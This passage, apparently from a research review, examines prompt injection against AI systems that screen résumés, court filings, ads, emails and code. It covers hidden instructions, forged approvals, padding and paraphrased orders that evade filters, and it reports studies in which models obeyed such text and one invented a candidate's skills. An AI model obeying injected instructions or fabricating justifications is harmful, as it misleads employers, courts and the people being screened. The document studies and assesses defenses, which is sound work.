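| GPT-5 mini, minimal reasoning | 92% | 97% | 94% | 96% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning | 21% | 17% | 9% | 38% |

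Job manipulation worked best on most models, but the comparison is uneven. The order was a single sentence, while the job manipulation text was much longer and also included orders to give the top label. Its success may therefore be partly due to repetition or to those orders, as well as to the false requirements.

Hidden keywords were the least effective technique on most models, although they are the most common form of hidden text in real résumés. A bare list of terms is less likely to raise a résumé's rank with a model that reads the whole profile than with a search tool that counts matches. This supports the view that most applicants who hide text are still targeting older software, whatever employers now use.

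With GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini at minimal reasoning, every type of text, even keywords, raised the label in more than 80% of cases. Mu and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's safety training may be responsible, because it is based on whether a reply is harmful, and a favourable hiring label is harmless. They did not test this explanation, nor did they insert harmless hidden text to check whether almost any addition would raise the label. Some labels may also have risen by chance, which matters most for the lowest rates in the table.

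A higher label may be correct, so the researchers also asked three people with technical hiring experience to label 61 pairs. All three agreed on only 20 pairs, 19 of which they labelled "no match". Without manipulation, the models labelled these 19 unsuitable candidates as potential or strong matches about 5% of the time. With manipulation, they raised the label in 42% of cases, averaged over all models and attacks. The sample is small, but it is the study's best evidence that hidden text can raise the labels of candidates whom an employer would reject.

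The models' decisions differed widely even without an attack. On 463 unaltered pairs, a DeepSeek model accepted 80% of candidates and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 20%. Those two and a Qwen model all gave the same label to only about one pair in five.

### Whether reasoning helps

In the table above, reasoning lowered the manipulation's success rates against GPT-5 mini from over 90% to between 9% and 38%. A model that reasons has more chances to notice that a passage doesn't belong in a résumé. But it could also use the extra steps to build a better case for the wrong candidate, which is the concern behind *Trojan Horses in Recruiting* (Wirth, 2026).

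Wirth compared two variants of the open model Qwen3 30B, a standard one and one trained to reason before it answers. Each received a synthetic job advertisement for a data scientist and three synthetic CVs, and had to recommend one candidate. The best candidate had a doctorate in computational linguistics. The worst, Jonas Becker, had a business degree and experience as a supermarket cashier. With unaltered CVs, both variants recommended the candidate with the doctorate.

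Wirth then hid an instruction in Becker's CV to recommend him and disparage the other candidates. Both the standard model and the reasoning model followed the instruction, but they justified the choice differently. The standard model credited Becker with Python experience that his CV did not mention, an error a recruiter could find by checking. The reasoning model invented no technical skills. Its stated reasons were that a native German speaker would fit in best at a company in Mannheim and that the strongest candidate's research was too narrow.

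A more elaborate hidden text instructed the models to present specific weaknesses as strengths, including a mediocre degree grade. The standard model used most of the suggested arguments but left out the grade. The reasoning model included it, but also revealed the manipulation by writing that Becker's basic database skills could be "reframed as" something more impressive. Wirth suggests that this happens when a model has to justify an illogical order, though he also considers that this model's design or training may be the cause.

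The study consists of six replies, one from each variant in each of three conditions. It shows that a hidden instruction can produce a plausible recommendation for an unqualified person, but not how often. One success in one attempt could come from a trick that nearly always works or from one that works one time in ten. The difference between the variants could also be ordinary variation between replies. Wirth acknowledges that his design does not measure frequencies and calls for a larger study with repeated trials. He argues that recruiters would find the reasoning model's case harder to see through, but no recruiters read the letters.

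The larger tests suggest that reasoning offers some protection, but not complete protection. Wirth's result still matters for the manipulated résumés that get through, because a recruiter who reads only the model's explanation may find nothing to question.

### The cost of a defense to honest applicants

Mu and colleagues tested two defenses on a model they could retrain. The simpler one was a line in the prompt telling the model to reject any candidate who was trying to cheat. The other was to train the model on 10,000 general examples, none taken from résumés. These examples used texts with an unrelated instruction inserted, so that the model would learn to point out such instructions instead of obeying them.

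Both defenses also changed the verdicts on honest candidates. In this table, "accepted" means the model labelled an unaltered profile a potential or strong match.

| Defense | Average fall in attack success | Honest candidates accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.2% |
| Prompt warning | 10.1 points | 33.7% |
| Retraining | 15.4 points | 35.9% |
| Both | 26.3 points | 26.8% |

The researchers give the combined defense a utility score of 80.6% because it lowered the acceptance rate by 19.4 percentage points. The model accepted 42% fewer honest candidates than it did without the defense.

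The trade-off looks even worse when manipulation is rare. If 100 of 10,000 applications are manipulated and the average rates apply, the combined defense would prevent about 26 successful attacks and reject about 1,920 honest candidates whom the model would otherwise have accepted, or more than 70 for each attack prevented. Some of those candidates may have deserved rejection, since the baseline is the model's own earlier decisions, which may have been wrong. But an employer that added such a defense without checking its effect on honest applicants could do more harm than the cheating.

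The wording of the warning may explain part of its downside. Mu and colleagues told the model to reject cheats, which could lead it to penalize anything that looks like cheating. At Indeed, Akdemir and Levy told the model to disregard instructions in the résumé and continue the assessment. One version also said that every candidate was attempting manipulation, and the researchers were surprised to find no downside for four of the five OpenAI models they tested. The fifth, o4-mini, sometimes refused to answer.

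Their test was also much larger, covering 1,564 pairs of jobs and job seekers. The model scored each résumé from 0 to 4 on about ten criteria set by the employer. A score of 0 meant the résumé had no evidence for a criterion, so an attack counted as successful if it substantially reduced the share of zeros. The researchers tried ten hidden texts, from fake system commands to pleas about illness and hungry children, with 24 ways of building the prompt. The reasoning model o4-mini resisted all ten without special measures. The smaller gpt-4.1-mini did so when the prompt combined explicit warnings with other safeguards. These results are encouraging, but they apply only to the ten texts, which the researchers wrote with the help of another model and did not adapt to each defense.

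### Filters against rephrased orders

An operator can also try to remove suspicious text before the model sees it. The simplest filter is a list of forbidden phrases, but it fails when applicants use other words. Augey and colleagues tested a list of 35 phrases on 168 real résumés that contained injections. The list raised no false alarms but caught only 37% of the injections. It caught 0.2% of synthetic injections that the researchers had varied and usually disguised.

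Barach measured the same weakness in *ResumeShield*. Half of the 72 manipulated documents used well-known wording, and half used paraphrases he had written to evade his own filter. He switched parts of the defense on and off and counted the attacks that still worked.

| Defense switched on | Attacks that still worked |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Removal of known phrases | 61.1% |
| Removal of text that a browser would not display | 33.3% |
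| All filters | 16.7% |
| Content tagging alone | 0% |
| All filters and content tagging | 0% |

The 16.7% of attacks that got through amounts to 12 documents. Barach explains that they got through because removing known phrases doesn't catch paraphrases. If all 12 were paraphrased, the filters stopped every familiar attack but missed a third of the paraphrased ones. In that case, the overall figure depends on his decision to use equal numbers of familiar and paraphrased attacks, and it would be higher if more attackers paraphrased.

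The zero for content tagging was guaranteed because Barach's simulated screener looked for instructions only outside the tagged text. It gave the candidate 100 points if it recognised one there, and otherwise scored the qualifications inside the tags.

Barach acknowledges that a real model would respect tags only partially and that the zero result does not predict a deployed system's performance. He maintains, however, that separation would still outperform filtering. The simulation cannot establish this, because its rules guaranteed that order. If a real model obeyed tagged instructions in one document out of five, tagging alone would do worse than his filters. The experiment tests the filters, which had to handle wording they did not recognise, but it does not measure how well tagging works.

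All four manipulated documents that Barach's detector missed contained rephrased instructions in plain view. Rephrasing defeats a check on wording, but the applicant must still either hide the instruction, which a check for hidden text can detect, or leave it visible, which would look incriminating to a recruiter. Barach calls this the concealment dilemma. It applies less to praise. A recruiter might have read the sentence of praise that moved résumés up DeepSeek's ranking as ordinary boasting.

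### From a test pipeline to a hiring product

In the experiments by Baxi and Wirth, the model received whole CVs in a single prompt. Mu and colleagues gave it one profile at a time, with the code that hid the added text still in place. Many commercial products split a résumé into fields before any model scores it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this step tends to lose plain commands but not hidden skills. If so, the laboratory results overstate the danger from commands and understate the danger from hidden skills.

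Parsing a résumé into fields would not stop every hidden instruction. Mu and colleagues tested hidden text in four places, including the profile's own fields, such as name and current position. These fields were the most effective place in half of the twelve configurations. Parsing helps only if the software discards text that doesn't belong in a field or if no model reads the field afterwards.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) takes the second approach further by describing a system in which the model turns the job requirements into search queries and other software ranks the résumés by similarity. The model never reads a raw résumé, so an applicant cannot use one to give the model instructions or to discredit rivals, as Becker's CV did. A manipulated résumé can still rank higher by looking like a better match, just as a well-written one can.

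Indeed's experiment is the closest of these to commercial use, because it used real job seekers and the employers' own criteria. But it tested a tool that the company was still evaluating, and it measured scores on individual criteria, not who got an interview. In a working system, the effect of a higher score also depends on the number of applicants, the cut-off and whether a recruiter opens the file.

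The results also go out of date quickly, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released newer models since these tests. Across the configurations that Mu and colleagues tried, the same hidden instruction succeeded between 8% and 92% of the time. An employer therefore cannot infer its own risk from a rate measured on another model, or on an earlier version of the one it uses.

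## Hidden instructions in court filings in Brazil and Connecticut

Since May 2026, judges in Brazil and Connecticut have punished several lawyers and one self-represented plaintiff for hiding messages to AI in their filings. Courts give written reasons for their decisions, so a court case can reveal more than a rejected job application, including who submitted the hidden text, how it was discovered and what the judge did about it.

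Brazilian courts make heavy use of software. Sagin, in *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, an article for the Mato Grosso bar association, reports that the national database of court records held about 3.6 billion documents in 2023. The labour courts share a generative AI tool called Galileu, which one regional court developed and the labour courts' governing council adopted nationally. Marques writes in *Prompt injection* that it helps judges and their staff draft rulings. The EU AI Act classes such tools as high-risk, the category with its strictest duties short of a ban. Brazil's rules allow AI only as an aid and leave the judge fully responsible for the decision, so an injection that worked on Galileu would distort a draft, which a judge might or might not correct.

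### A labour claim in Parauapebas

The first of these rulings came from a labour court in Parauapebas, in the northern state of Pará. A worker had asked the court to recognise that he was an employee and award him severance, overtime and hazard pay, a claim worth about R$842,500. His lawyers' petition contained an instruction to artificial intelligence, in white type on a white background, to contest the petition only superficially and leave the documents unchallenged, whatever other command the software received. On 12 May 2026, the judge fined the two lawyers jointly 10% of the value of the claim, about R$84,250 (some $16,000), and notified the bar.

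Accounts differ on whether the judge or the Galileu software discovered the hidden instructions. Sagin credits the judge, who noticed irregularities in the document and changed the colour of the type. The regional court that developed Galileu credits the software in a statement reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Hidden Prompt Injection in Brazilian Labor-Court Petition Reportedly Tried to Manipulate Galileu* (2026). Zeller's *Brazilian Court Sanctions Lawyers for Prompt Injection in Court Filing* also credits the software, and cites a report by the news site G1 that Galileu blocked the suspicious text from being processed. The accounts are compatible if Galileu flagged the text and the judge then checked the file.

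The hidden line may have been meant for a defense lawyer who pastes the petition into a chatbot and asks for a reply, rather than for the court. Its wording concerns contesting the petition and challenging its documents, which is the defendant's role, not the judge's. The judge found that the line was aimed at any AI the opposing party or the court might use, and that it could have produced either a weak defense or a biased draft judgment. The second effect is harder to infer from the wording. According to Lerer, in *When Text Became a Weapon*, the defendant never filed a response or came to the hearing, so there was no defense for the line to weaken. The worker won part of his claim.

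The judge relied on two articles of Brazil's Code of Civil Procedure. Article 5 requires everyone in a case to act in good faith, and Article 77 allows a fine of up to 20% of the claim for an "act against the dignity of justice". He chose half the maximum, weighing the gravity of the conduct and the need to deter others against the absence of any concrete harm.

Sagin quotes the ruling at length but reports no argument from the lawyers. Article 77 normally exempts lawyers from these fines and leaves their discipline to the bar. The judge reasoned that the exemption protects a lawyer's independence in representing a client, and that sabotaging the court's systems is not representation. Sagin considers this reasoning sound, but it is the part of the ruling most open to challenge, because the article already leaves misconduct by lawyers to the bar. The judge also refused to fine the worker,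 because only a lawyer may draft a petition and the worker had no hand in the text.

### A courier's appeal in Bahia

The target was less in doubt in the Bahia case. A motorcycle courier had lost a claim for overtime and other pay, and his lawyer appealed to the regional labour court for Bahia, TRT-5. The last page had an instruction in white type, below the lawyer's name, to grant everything the appeal requested. The appeal was dated 6 May 2026, six days before the Parauapebas ruling, so the lawyer could not have known about that fine.

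Galileu flagged "anomalous imperative behaviour" while the staff of the reporting judge, Léa Nunes, were preparing a draft. It highlighted only the last two words of the hidden sentence. The staff found the rest by copying the appeal into Microsoft Word, and the court's technology department confirmed the finding.

On 1 July the court fined the lawyer 10% of the value of the claim for litigating in bad faith and R$30,000 for an act against the dignity of justice. Nunes wanted to fine the courier as well, but her two colleagues outvoted her because he had taken no part in the lawyer's misconduct. The court also referred the lawyer to the bar for discipline, to the federal police for a criminal inquiry and to federal prosecutors. It named procedural fraud and unlawful access to a computer device as possible crimes but did not decide whether the lawyer had committed either.

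The court then granted the appeal. The courier won overtime, compensation for shortened breaks, a 10% supplement for stockroom work and a penalty because the company had paid his severance in instalments. The judges justified these awards with evidence. For example, they disregarded the company's witness because he denied bonus payments that the company's representative had admitted, and they accepted a former colleague's account of the stockroom work. Nunes wrote that she had ignored the hidden order completely, so the courier's win doesn't show that it worked. The case also doesn't show whether the order could have influenced Galileu had the alert failed, because nobody published what the software would have drafted with and without it.

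### A paper copy in Connecticut

In October 2025, Matthew Elliott, representing himself, sued the New York Bariatric Group over alleged privacy violations and discrimination. 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* first reported that his filings the following summer contained instructions in 3-point white type. The instructions told any AI model to agree with him and to treat a clerk's earlier denial of his request as an error that needed correcting. Gizmodo's *Dude Reportedly Hides Prompt Injections in Legal Filing* dates one of these filings to 26 July 2026, eleven days before the court's decision. Berman (2026), in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection*, spells the plaintiff's name "Elliot", but the law firm Alston & Bird spells it "Elliott" in a citation that includes the docket number.

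Unusual white space in the filings led to the discovery of the hidden text. Bush and Gray (2026), in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, write that Judge Walter Spader noticed it while reviewing the filings on paper. Zeller, in *First U.S. Court Sanctions a Litigant for Hiding AI Instructions*, credits a court employee instead. The decision, as Berman quotes it, attributes the discovery to "the Court", which could mean either the judge or the employee. In both accounts, a person found the text without a detector. Connecticut's courts do not use AI to review or decide filings, and Spader denied the motion on its merits.

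Spader ordered Elliott to explain why he should not face a sanction. After receiving notice of the hearing, Elliott filed more documents with hidden text, including jokes and a link to a scene from the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*. He told 404 Media that the original filing was an "audit" of the court's systems, and that if anyone discovered the instruction, this would confirm that an AI system had processed the document. But a person discovered it while reading on paper, and an audit would not have required asking for a ruling in his favour. Spader did not find the explanation credible.

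The decision compares the hidden text to an *ex parte* communication, in which one side addresses the judge without the other side's knowledge. Courts restrict such contact because the opponent cannot answer an argument it has not seen. Spader also compared the conduct to sending an automated agent to communicate secretly with a juror. The *ex parte* comparison applies whether or not the court had any AI, because Elliott's opponent received the same filing and had just as little chance of seeing the hidden text.

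Elliott kept his case and his access to the courthouse, but he can no longer file electronically and must bring paper documents to the clerk's office in person. The penalty is milder than the Brazilian fines, but it suits the offence because white text disappears when a document is printed.

### Cases in Brazil's highest courts

By September, hidden text had reached Brazil's Supreme Court. Macia (2026), in *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso*, describes a lawyer who represented a public employee after the Minas Gerais courts annulled her appointment under a racial quota. He hid a passage of more than 400 words twice in one filing, arguing for his client and suggesting the outcome. Apart from the suggested outcome, the passage resembles the padding in manipulated résumés more than the one-line orders in Parauapebas and Bahia. Agência Brasil's *Zanin manda investigar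 uso de IA para burlar sistema do STF* (2026) reports that a detection tool built by the court's technology staff caught it.

The lawyer admitted what he had done and said his client knew nothing about it. He said he had acted out of distress because the lower courts had not examined his argument. Justice Cristiano Zanin replied that he does not use AI to analyse cases. On 25 September, the first day of voting, Zanin and Justice Alexandre de Moraes voted for a fine of two monthly minimum wages (R$3,242).

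A week later Moraes fined another lawyer R$5,000, according to Maia's *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection* (2026). He represented a man accused over the attacks on Brazil's government buildings on 8 January 2023. Small print at the top of the petition contained an instruction for the software to refuse commands from GPT. The instruction didn't request a particular ruling, so it is unclear how it would have helped the client. The lawyer says he did not know the text was there and has appealed, according to RedeTV!'s *Advogado é multado por comando escondido para driblar IA no STF* (2026).

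| Case | Who or what found the text | Court's use of AI | Result for the client | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parauapebas, May 2026 | Galileu or the judge | Drafting help | Won in part; the defendant never appeared | About R$84,250 |
| Bahia, July 2026 | Galileu, then staff | Drafting help | Won the appeal on the evidence | 10% of the claim plus R$30,000 |
| Connecticut, August 2026 | A person reading on paper | None | Lost the motion | No electronic filing |
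| Supreme Court, September 2026 | The court's detection tool | None by Zanin, he says | Not yet reported | Two votes for R$3,242 |

None of the hidden instructions in these cases has been shown to work. The sanctions also had little to do with how much danger the instructions posed. The longest and most elaborate passage drew the smallest proposed fine, while the Parauapebas lawyers owed 26 times as much, mainly because their client's claim was large.

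### Why the number of detected cases says little

Bonin (2026) reported on 11 November, in *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais*, that the Superior Court of Justice, Brazil's highest court for non-constitutional matters, had found hidden commands in at least 40 filings. One of them, in a murder case, contained a request that AI accept the defense's arguments. Ten days earlier, the television programme *Fantástico* had counted 83 cases across Brazilian courts, according to RedeTV!. The two counts probably overlap.

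Neither figure comes with the number of filings the courts checked, so neither can be turned into a rate like the one in the hireEZ study. The share of hidden commands the courts missed is also unreported. The 83 detected cases could come from a total of 90 if the courts caught nearly all of them, or 8,300 if they caught 1%.

The count also depends on how hard courts look. In a technical note of 9 June, the National Justice Council (CNJ), which oversees most of Brazil's courts, told them how to prevent and detect hidden commands. CNJ (2026) stated that the risk was no longer hypothetical. Some of the cases reported since then may have been found only because courts began searching. *A tentativa 'invisível' de manipular a Justiça com IA que preocupa tribunais* (Tavares, 2026) uses the phrase "tip of the iceberg" in its headline. That may prove right, but nobody has measured how many cases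 remain undetected.

Detected cases are not a random sample of attempts, either. In Bahia, Galileu flagged a command, but it might not have flagged a hidden argument. Sagin expects later audits of the national database to find hidden text easily, because the database stores documents as plain text. A search could find sentences that address an AI by name, but it couldn't distinguish a hidden paragraph of legal argument from visible text, because plain text doesn't record colour.

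The biggest gap is that court records can hardly show when a hidden instruction has worked on a lawyer's chatbot, which is the kind of success that the Parauapebas line's wording suits best. If the line had reached a defense lawyer's chatbot and produced a feeble reply, the court would have seen only that reply. The lawyer might never have learned why it was feeble, and would have had little reason to tell anyone.

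None of this means that undetected attempts usually work. Many must have gone to judges who, like Spader, read the filing themselves.

### Why an attempt was enough

All three rulings punished the filing of the hidden text, regardless of its effect. The Parauapebas judge called the wrong a formal one, meaning that it was complete as soon as the lawyers submitted a document containing the command, so he did not have to find that any software had obeyed. Spader reached the same result by comparing the text to a lie that its intended victim never reads. "That the attempt failed to strike a target does not excuse its impropriety," he wrote.

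The judges gave somewhat different reasons for finding the conduct wrong. The Parauapebas court treated it as a breach of good faith and an affront to the court. The Bahia court added bad-faith litigation as a separate ground, with its own fine, and treated the invisibility of the text as evidence of deliberate fraud. Spader emphasised deception of both the court and the opponent. Connecticut had published a rule on generative AI in June 2026, but it mainly requires people to verify what an AI tool produces, such as case citations. Zeller explains that Spader noted this gap and relied on the older duty of candour, which requires honesty with the court.

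There is also a practical reason to punish the attempt itself. Proving that a hidden instruction had an effect would require testing the court's software repeatedly and then showing that the judge had relied on the result. Few courts would want to investigate their own work in this way. A rule requiring such proof would let nearly everyone off, including those whose attempts had worked.

Punishing an attempt requires proof of intent. The intelligence centre of the Minas Gerais courts distinguishes careless use of AI, such as citing cases that a chatbot invented, from hidden commands, which it treats as inherently deliberate (CIJMG, 2026). That inference is fair when someone types a command in white and files it, but weaker when a lawyer signs a document that a colleague prepared or that came from a template. The same risk arises with résumés. In June the Rondônia bar provisionally suspended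 a lawyer over hidden commands before it had formally received the court's notice, according to Rondônia Dinâmica's *OAB RO afasta cautelamente advogado investigado por uso de prompt injection* (2026). The lawyer whom Moraes fined R$5,000 denies knowing about the text, and if the court believes him, it will have to decide whether signing the petition was enough to punish him.

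## Scam pages, phishing emails and abusive code addressed to automated reviewers

In fraud control, unlike in the courts, most of the published evidence comes from security companies, which find manipulated pages, emails and code while monitoring the web and their customers' systems. These companies sell protection, so they have a commercial reason to present each find as a serious threat. They don't see how an automated reviewer judged the document unless the reviewer is their own product.

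### A scam advertisement with a forged approval

In December 2025, Unit 42 reported a scam page for "military glasses" that contained hidden text for an AI ad reviewer, and it published a full account the following March. Shoppers saw a fake discount and invented customer comments, and a button led them to a checkout on another site. The hidden text included a forged statement that a compliance team had already validated the advertisement (data injection) and orders to the reviewer to approve it (instruction injection).

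The scammers made 24 attempts on this page, varying how they hid, encoded and phrased the message. According to Unit 42, if security software catches most of the versions, one may still reach the model. Labels in the code named some of the methods, possibly because someone was working through a list. About three-quarters of the pages in Unit 42's data contained only one injected prompt.

Unit 42 had the scam page but no ad checker's decision on it, and its report doesn't name any advertising platform that received the ad. The researchers say they know of no confirmed success, but several retellings omit this caveat. Wondrasek's *IPI in the Wild* describes the find as the first confirmed case of someone manipulating an AI ad reviewer. The website AI Productivity calls it the first documented use of prompt injection to defeat a commercial moderation system. It also credits the page with 24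 techniques, although Unit 42 counted only 22 in its entire study.

Evidence that the ad had run would not have settled the question, because scam ads without hidden text also get through review. The platform that runs the checker is best placed to compare the checker's verdicts on the ad with and without the hidden passages.

Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells web filtering, a secure browser and protection for AI systems, and the report recommends all three. The report also classifies the injected text in its data by intent. Attempts to get past AI content moderation made up 9.5%, behind attempts to make a model produce irrelevant output (28.6%) and to destroy data (14.2%). The report does not give the total or specify whether these are shares of web pages or of individual prompts. If they are shares of prompts and the total was about 250, the 24 attempts on the glasses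 page would account for the entire 9.5%.

### Searches of the wider web

On 23 April, Google (2026) published the results of a much broader search. It used Common Crawl, a public archive that takes a snapshot of two to three billion web pages each month. Google first scanned the pages for phrases typical of prompt injection, then used its Gemini model to assess whether each suspicious passage fitted the surrounding text. People checked the results. Most of the initial matches were false alarms, such as research papers and blog posts about prompt injection.

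The genuine cases were mostly pranks, guidance on how to summarise a site, attempts to get an AI assistant to recommend a business, and efforts to keep AI systems away. A small number aimed to steal data or delete files, and Google thought most of those were also experiments or pranks. None of Google's categories covers attempts to get a scam past a reviewer.

Google reported a 32% rise in malicious cases between November 2025 and February 2026. It gives no counts, so the rise could be from 50 to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares Google's search with one that the security company Forcepoint published in the same week. Neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but Forcepoint found the same templates on several domains and took them as a sign of organised tooling.

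Google sells advertising and AI services, so it has its own interest in how dangerous the web appears, but an academic study gives a similar picture. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) analysed 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million. Two further sources brought the collection to 15,387 injections, which the researchers sorted by purpose. Only 48 promoted a job candidate, and the researchers did not need a category for getting an advertisement approved.

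These searches do not contradict Unit 42, because they could easily have missed a page like the one it found. Both started from known phrases, many of them orders to ignore earlier instructions, whereas a forged approval can read like ordinary compliance language. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media, and a scammer can show a crawler a harmless version of a page. The samples differ too. Plain visible text was the most common delivery method in Unit 42's data, at 37.8%, while Khodayari and colleagues could confirm that an injection was visible in only 236 of their 15,387 cases. The evidence suggests that someone has tried to deceive an ad reviewer in this way, and that such attempts are rare or absent on the part of the web that researchers can search in bulk.

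Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections they found worked. They took 100 of them and asked 13 models to summarise the web pages containing them, supplying each page in four formats. The models followed the injected text in 81 of the 5,200 trials, or 1.6%. The highest rate was 8%, among small models that received only the extracted text. Models followed fewer injections when they also received the page's code, which can reveal that a passage is hidden. In six trials, a model pointed out the injection but followed it anyway, so a warning in a model's reply does not guarantee that the rest is sound.

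The models in these trials were summarising, and many of the injections were meant to produce nonsense or keep AI away. A forged approval might succeed more or less often than 1.6% of the time against a model that has to choose between "approve" and "reject".

### Phishing emails padded with newsletters and fiction

Sublime Security sells email-security software, including an AI agent called ASA that investigates suspicious messages. Two of its employees, Bertiger and Wescott, have described phishing emails whose hidden text contains no instructions for the AI model reading it.

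One email was a fake renewal notice for cloud storage, a common scam. Its code also contained text hidden from the recipient, which was the small print of a real Adidas newsletter from April 2026. The other email posed as a health-insurance announcement. Below the visible message was a long passage of fiction in type almost the same colour as the background. Bertiger and Wescott traced the passage, in which three people discuss the wording of a guide, to a romance novel on a reading site.

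The scammer chose a shoe discount because it has nothing to do with cloud storage. An email filter usually judges a message as a whole, and although the false brand name and the dangerous link are still there, most of the words now come from a newsletter that many people signed up to receive. According to Bertiger and Wescott, the scammer picked text that had already passed through spam filters, hoping that a message containing it would pass too. The fiction may have had a similar purpose, since many people subscribe to stories by email.

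This is dilution, like burying an expired certificate on the fifth page of a long résumé, except that the scammer hides the harmless material from human readers. Hiding content also makes the tactic resemble data injection, but a hidden diploma adds a false fact that bears directly on the decision. The newsletter only lowers the proportion of the message that looks suspicious, without adding any claim about the email.

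Bertiger and Wescott call the padding indirect prompt injection, but it is meant to make the model answer the operator's question ("Is this email malicious?") incorrectly, whereas a command is meant to replace that question with another task. Content tagging therefore offers as little protection against padding as it does against a hidden diploma.

The padding also does not prove that the sender was targeting a language model. Bertiger and Wescott describe the target as AI and machine-learning systems in general, which include older statistical filters. These filters learn which words are typical of wanted and unwanted mail, so a long harmless passage could mislead them too. It is similarly unclear which software applicants are trying to influence when they hide keywords in résumés.

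The familiar kind of injection, an order to ignore previous instructions, makes up less than 1% of what the company sees. Bertiger and Wescott do not specify whether this is a share of all malicious emails or only of those with injected text, which would imply very different numbers. They suggest that attackers have changed tactics because developers now routinely defend against such orders. That is plausible, but attackers may also prefer padding because they can use it without knowing what system will read the email, while an order works only on software that can follow instructions.

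Some phishing emails still contain hidden commands to AI reviewers. SC Media reported on a 2025 email, found by the security company StrongestLayer, that posed as an invoice from Booking.com. It contained a hidden instruction for an LLM to classify the message as benign, along with irrelevant hidden remarks in several languages that were probably there to confuse scanners. The attachment exploited a known Windows vulnerability.

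Sublime's software caught both padded emails. It flagged the storage scam for its brand impersonation, urgent language, suspicious links and a sender who had never written to the recipient. The newsletter text changed none of these. ASA identified the irrelevant story in the insurance email as a way to evade spam filters, so the padding counted against the message.

Bertiger and Wescott describe two emails that were caught, which is not enough to estimate how many got through, and their article ends with an offer to demonstrate the product. They accept that padding could change a verdict from suspicious to benign if the hidden text is rich enough and the other warning signs are weak, but they do not report how often that happens.

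### Notices to AI reviewers in abusive code

Cloudflare's *Threat report*, published on 29 April 2026, provides measurements for computer code. It describes an attempt from real use and a large test of the same idea. Cloudflare sells website security and hosting. Its Workers service runs customers' scripts on its network, and automated systems check those scripts for abuse.

In March 2026, the company's threat-research team was investigating a surge of scripts that used Workers to run proxy and VPN services. One script contained thousands of lines of notices to AI reviewers, repeated in several languages, that described the code as legitimate and safe. The notices were comments, which the computer skips when it runs the code. Anyone who opened the file could read them, so they were closer to a visible misstatement than to a hidden command.

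Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a malware prototype containing an instruction for AI models to report that it contained no malware. The instruction failed on both OpenAI models the researchers tried. Koi Security found a malicious software package with a message meant to reassure AI scanners. Developers had downloaded the package 18,988 times, according to The Hacker News (2025), but Koi does not know whether the message ever fooled a scanner.

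To measure the effect, Cloudflare took 100 scripts it had already blocked as malicious or abusive. About half were for phishing and a third for proxy services, and the rest were for abusive file hosting or streaming. The researchers inserted notices at random points in the code, in varying numbers and in five languages, and asked seven models whether each version was malicious. The table shows the percentage of scripts each model flagged when the notices were in English. Cloudflare does not name the models, but calls developers' flagship systems "frontier" and faster, cheaper ones "non-frontier".

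| Model | No notices | A moderate number | Heavy repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier 1 | 67% | 67% | 76% |
| Frontier 2 | 61% | 64% | 68% |
| Frontier 3 | 62% | 67% | 75% |
| Non-frontier 1 | 90% | 67% | 72% |
| Non-frontier 2 | 65% | 75% | 91% |
| Non-frontier 3 | 72% | 67% | 68% |
| Non-frontier 4 | 59% | 65% | 72% |

A few notices containing false assurances reduced the share of abusive scripts flagged by the first non-frontier model from 90% to 67%. This controlled test shows that the deception worked on that model, and there is no such evidence for the scam page or the phishing emails. But the same number of notices led four of the other models to flag more scripts and left one unchanged. Average detection across all seven models fell only from 68% to 67%.

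When the notices were repeated heavily, five of the seven models flagged more scripts than they had without any notices, and the average share flagged rose to about 75%. The models often treated the mass of assurances as a sign of fraud. The way the original script, with its thousands of lines, used the notices would therefore probably have made most of these models more likely to flag it. Cloudflare does not report what verdict its own system gave that script before the team found it.

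Differences of three to five points in the table could easily be chance, since each point represents roughly one script. The fall from 90% to 67% is too large to be chance. It is unclear how Cloudflare reached its total of 18,400 calls, since 100 scripts in 23 versions, each given once to seven models, would require 16,100. An eighth model would account for exactly the extra 2,300 calls, but repeated runs could also explain them.

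A more serious gap is that all 100 scripts were abusive. A model that answered "malicious" every time would have scored 100%, so a high detection rate does not show that a model can tell bad code from good. The first non-frontier model may have started at 90% partly because it tended to flag any script. It is also unclear how the notices would affect the review of an honest developer's script. Some developers now write comments for AI coding tools, and a reviewer that treats such comments as suspicious might block their scripts. Cloudflare mentions this risk but did not measure it.

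The results for different languages raise the same concern. When the researchers translated the most repetitive notices from English into Russian and left the code unchanged, one model's detection rate rose from 68% to 82%. The model described the Russian comments as a sign of social engineering. This bias improved detection of these scripts, but it could cause more false alarms for ordinary customers whose code has Russian comments.

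### Why the models missed long files

The length of a script affected detection far more than the content of the notices did. Without any notices, the models flagged about 96% of the 54 smallest scripts, 70% of the next 13 and only 17.6% of the 33 largest. Adding notices to the largest scripts lowered detection by another four or five percentage points. Most of the length came from legitimate software libraries, ready-made components that programmers routinely include in their work, so a few lines that steal passwords can be a tiny part of such a file.

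Cloudflare gives two explanations. The first is that a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and never receives anything beyond that limit. Only the second involves dilution, in which the harmless code may draw the model's attention away from the harmful part even when the whole file fits.

The published figures mix the effects of dilution and truncation. Cloudflare had to shorten 47 of the 100 scripts to fit at least one model, and by the limits it describes, none of the 33 largest scripts could have fitted in full into any model. Some models may therefore never have received the harmful lines, so the 17.6% does not measure dilution alone. Cloudflare reports that models missed harmful code even when they could read all the code around it, including code that sent stolen data out through Telegram, but it gives no separate detection rate for those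 cases.

Cloudflare compared long scripts with different, shorter ones instead of adding harmless code to a short script. The long scripts may also have contained different kinds of abuse or disguised it better. A direct test of dilution would use the same script with and without the extra material, as the test of the notices did. The evidence is still stronger than any available for résumés or emails, but it supports the broad conclusion that these models often miss abuse in very long files better than it supports a precise explanation of why.

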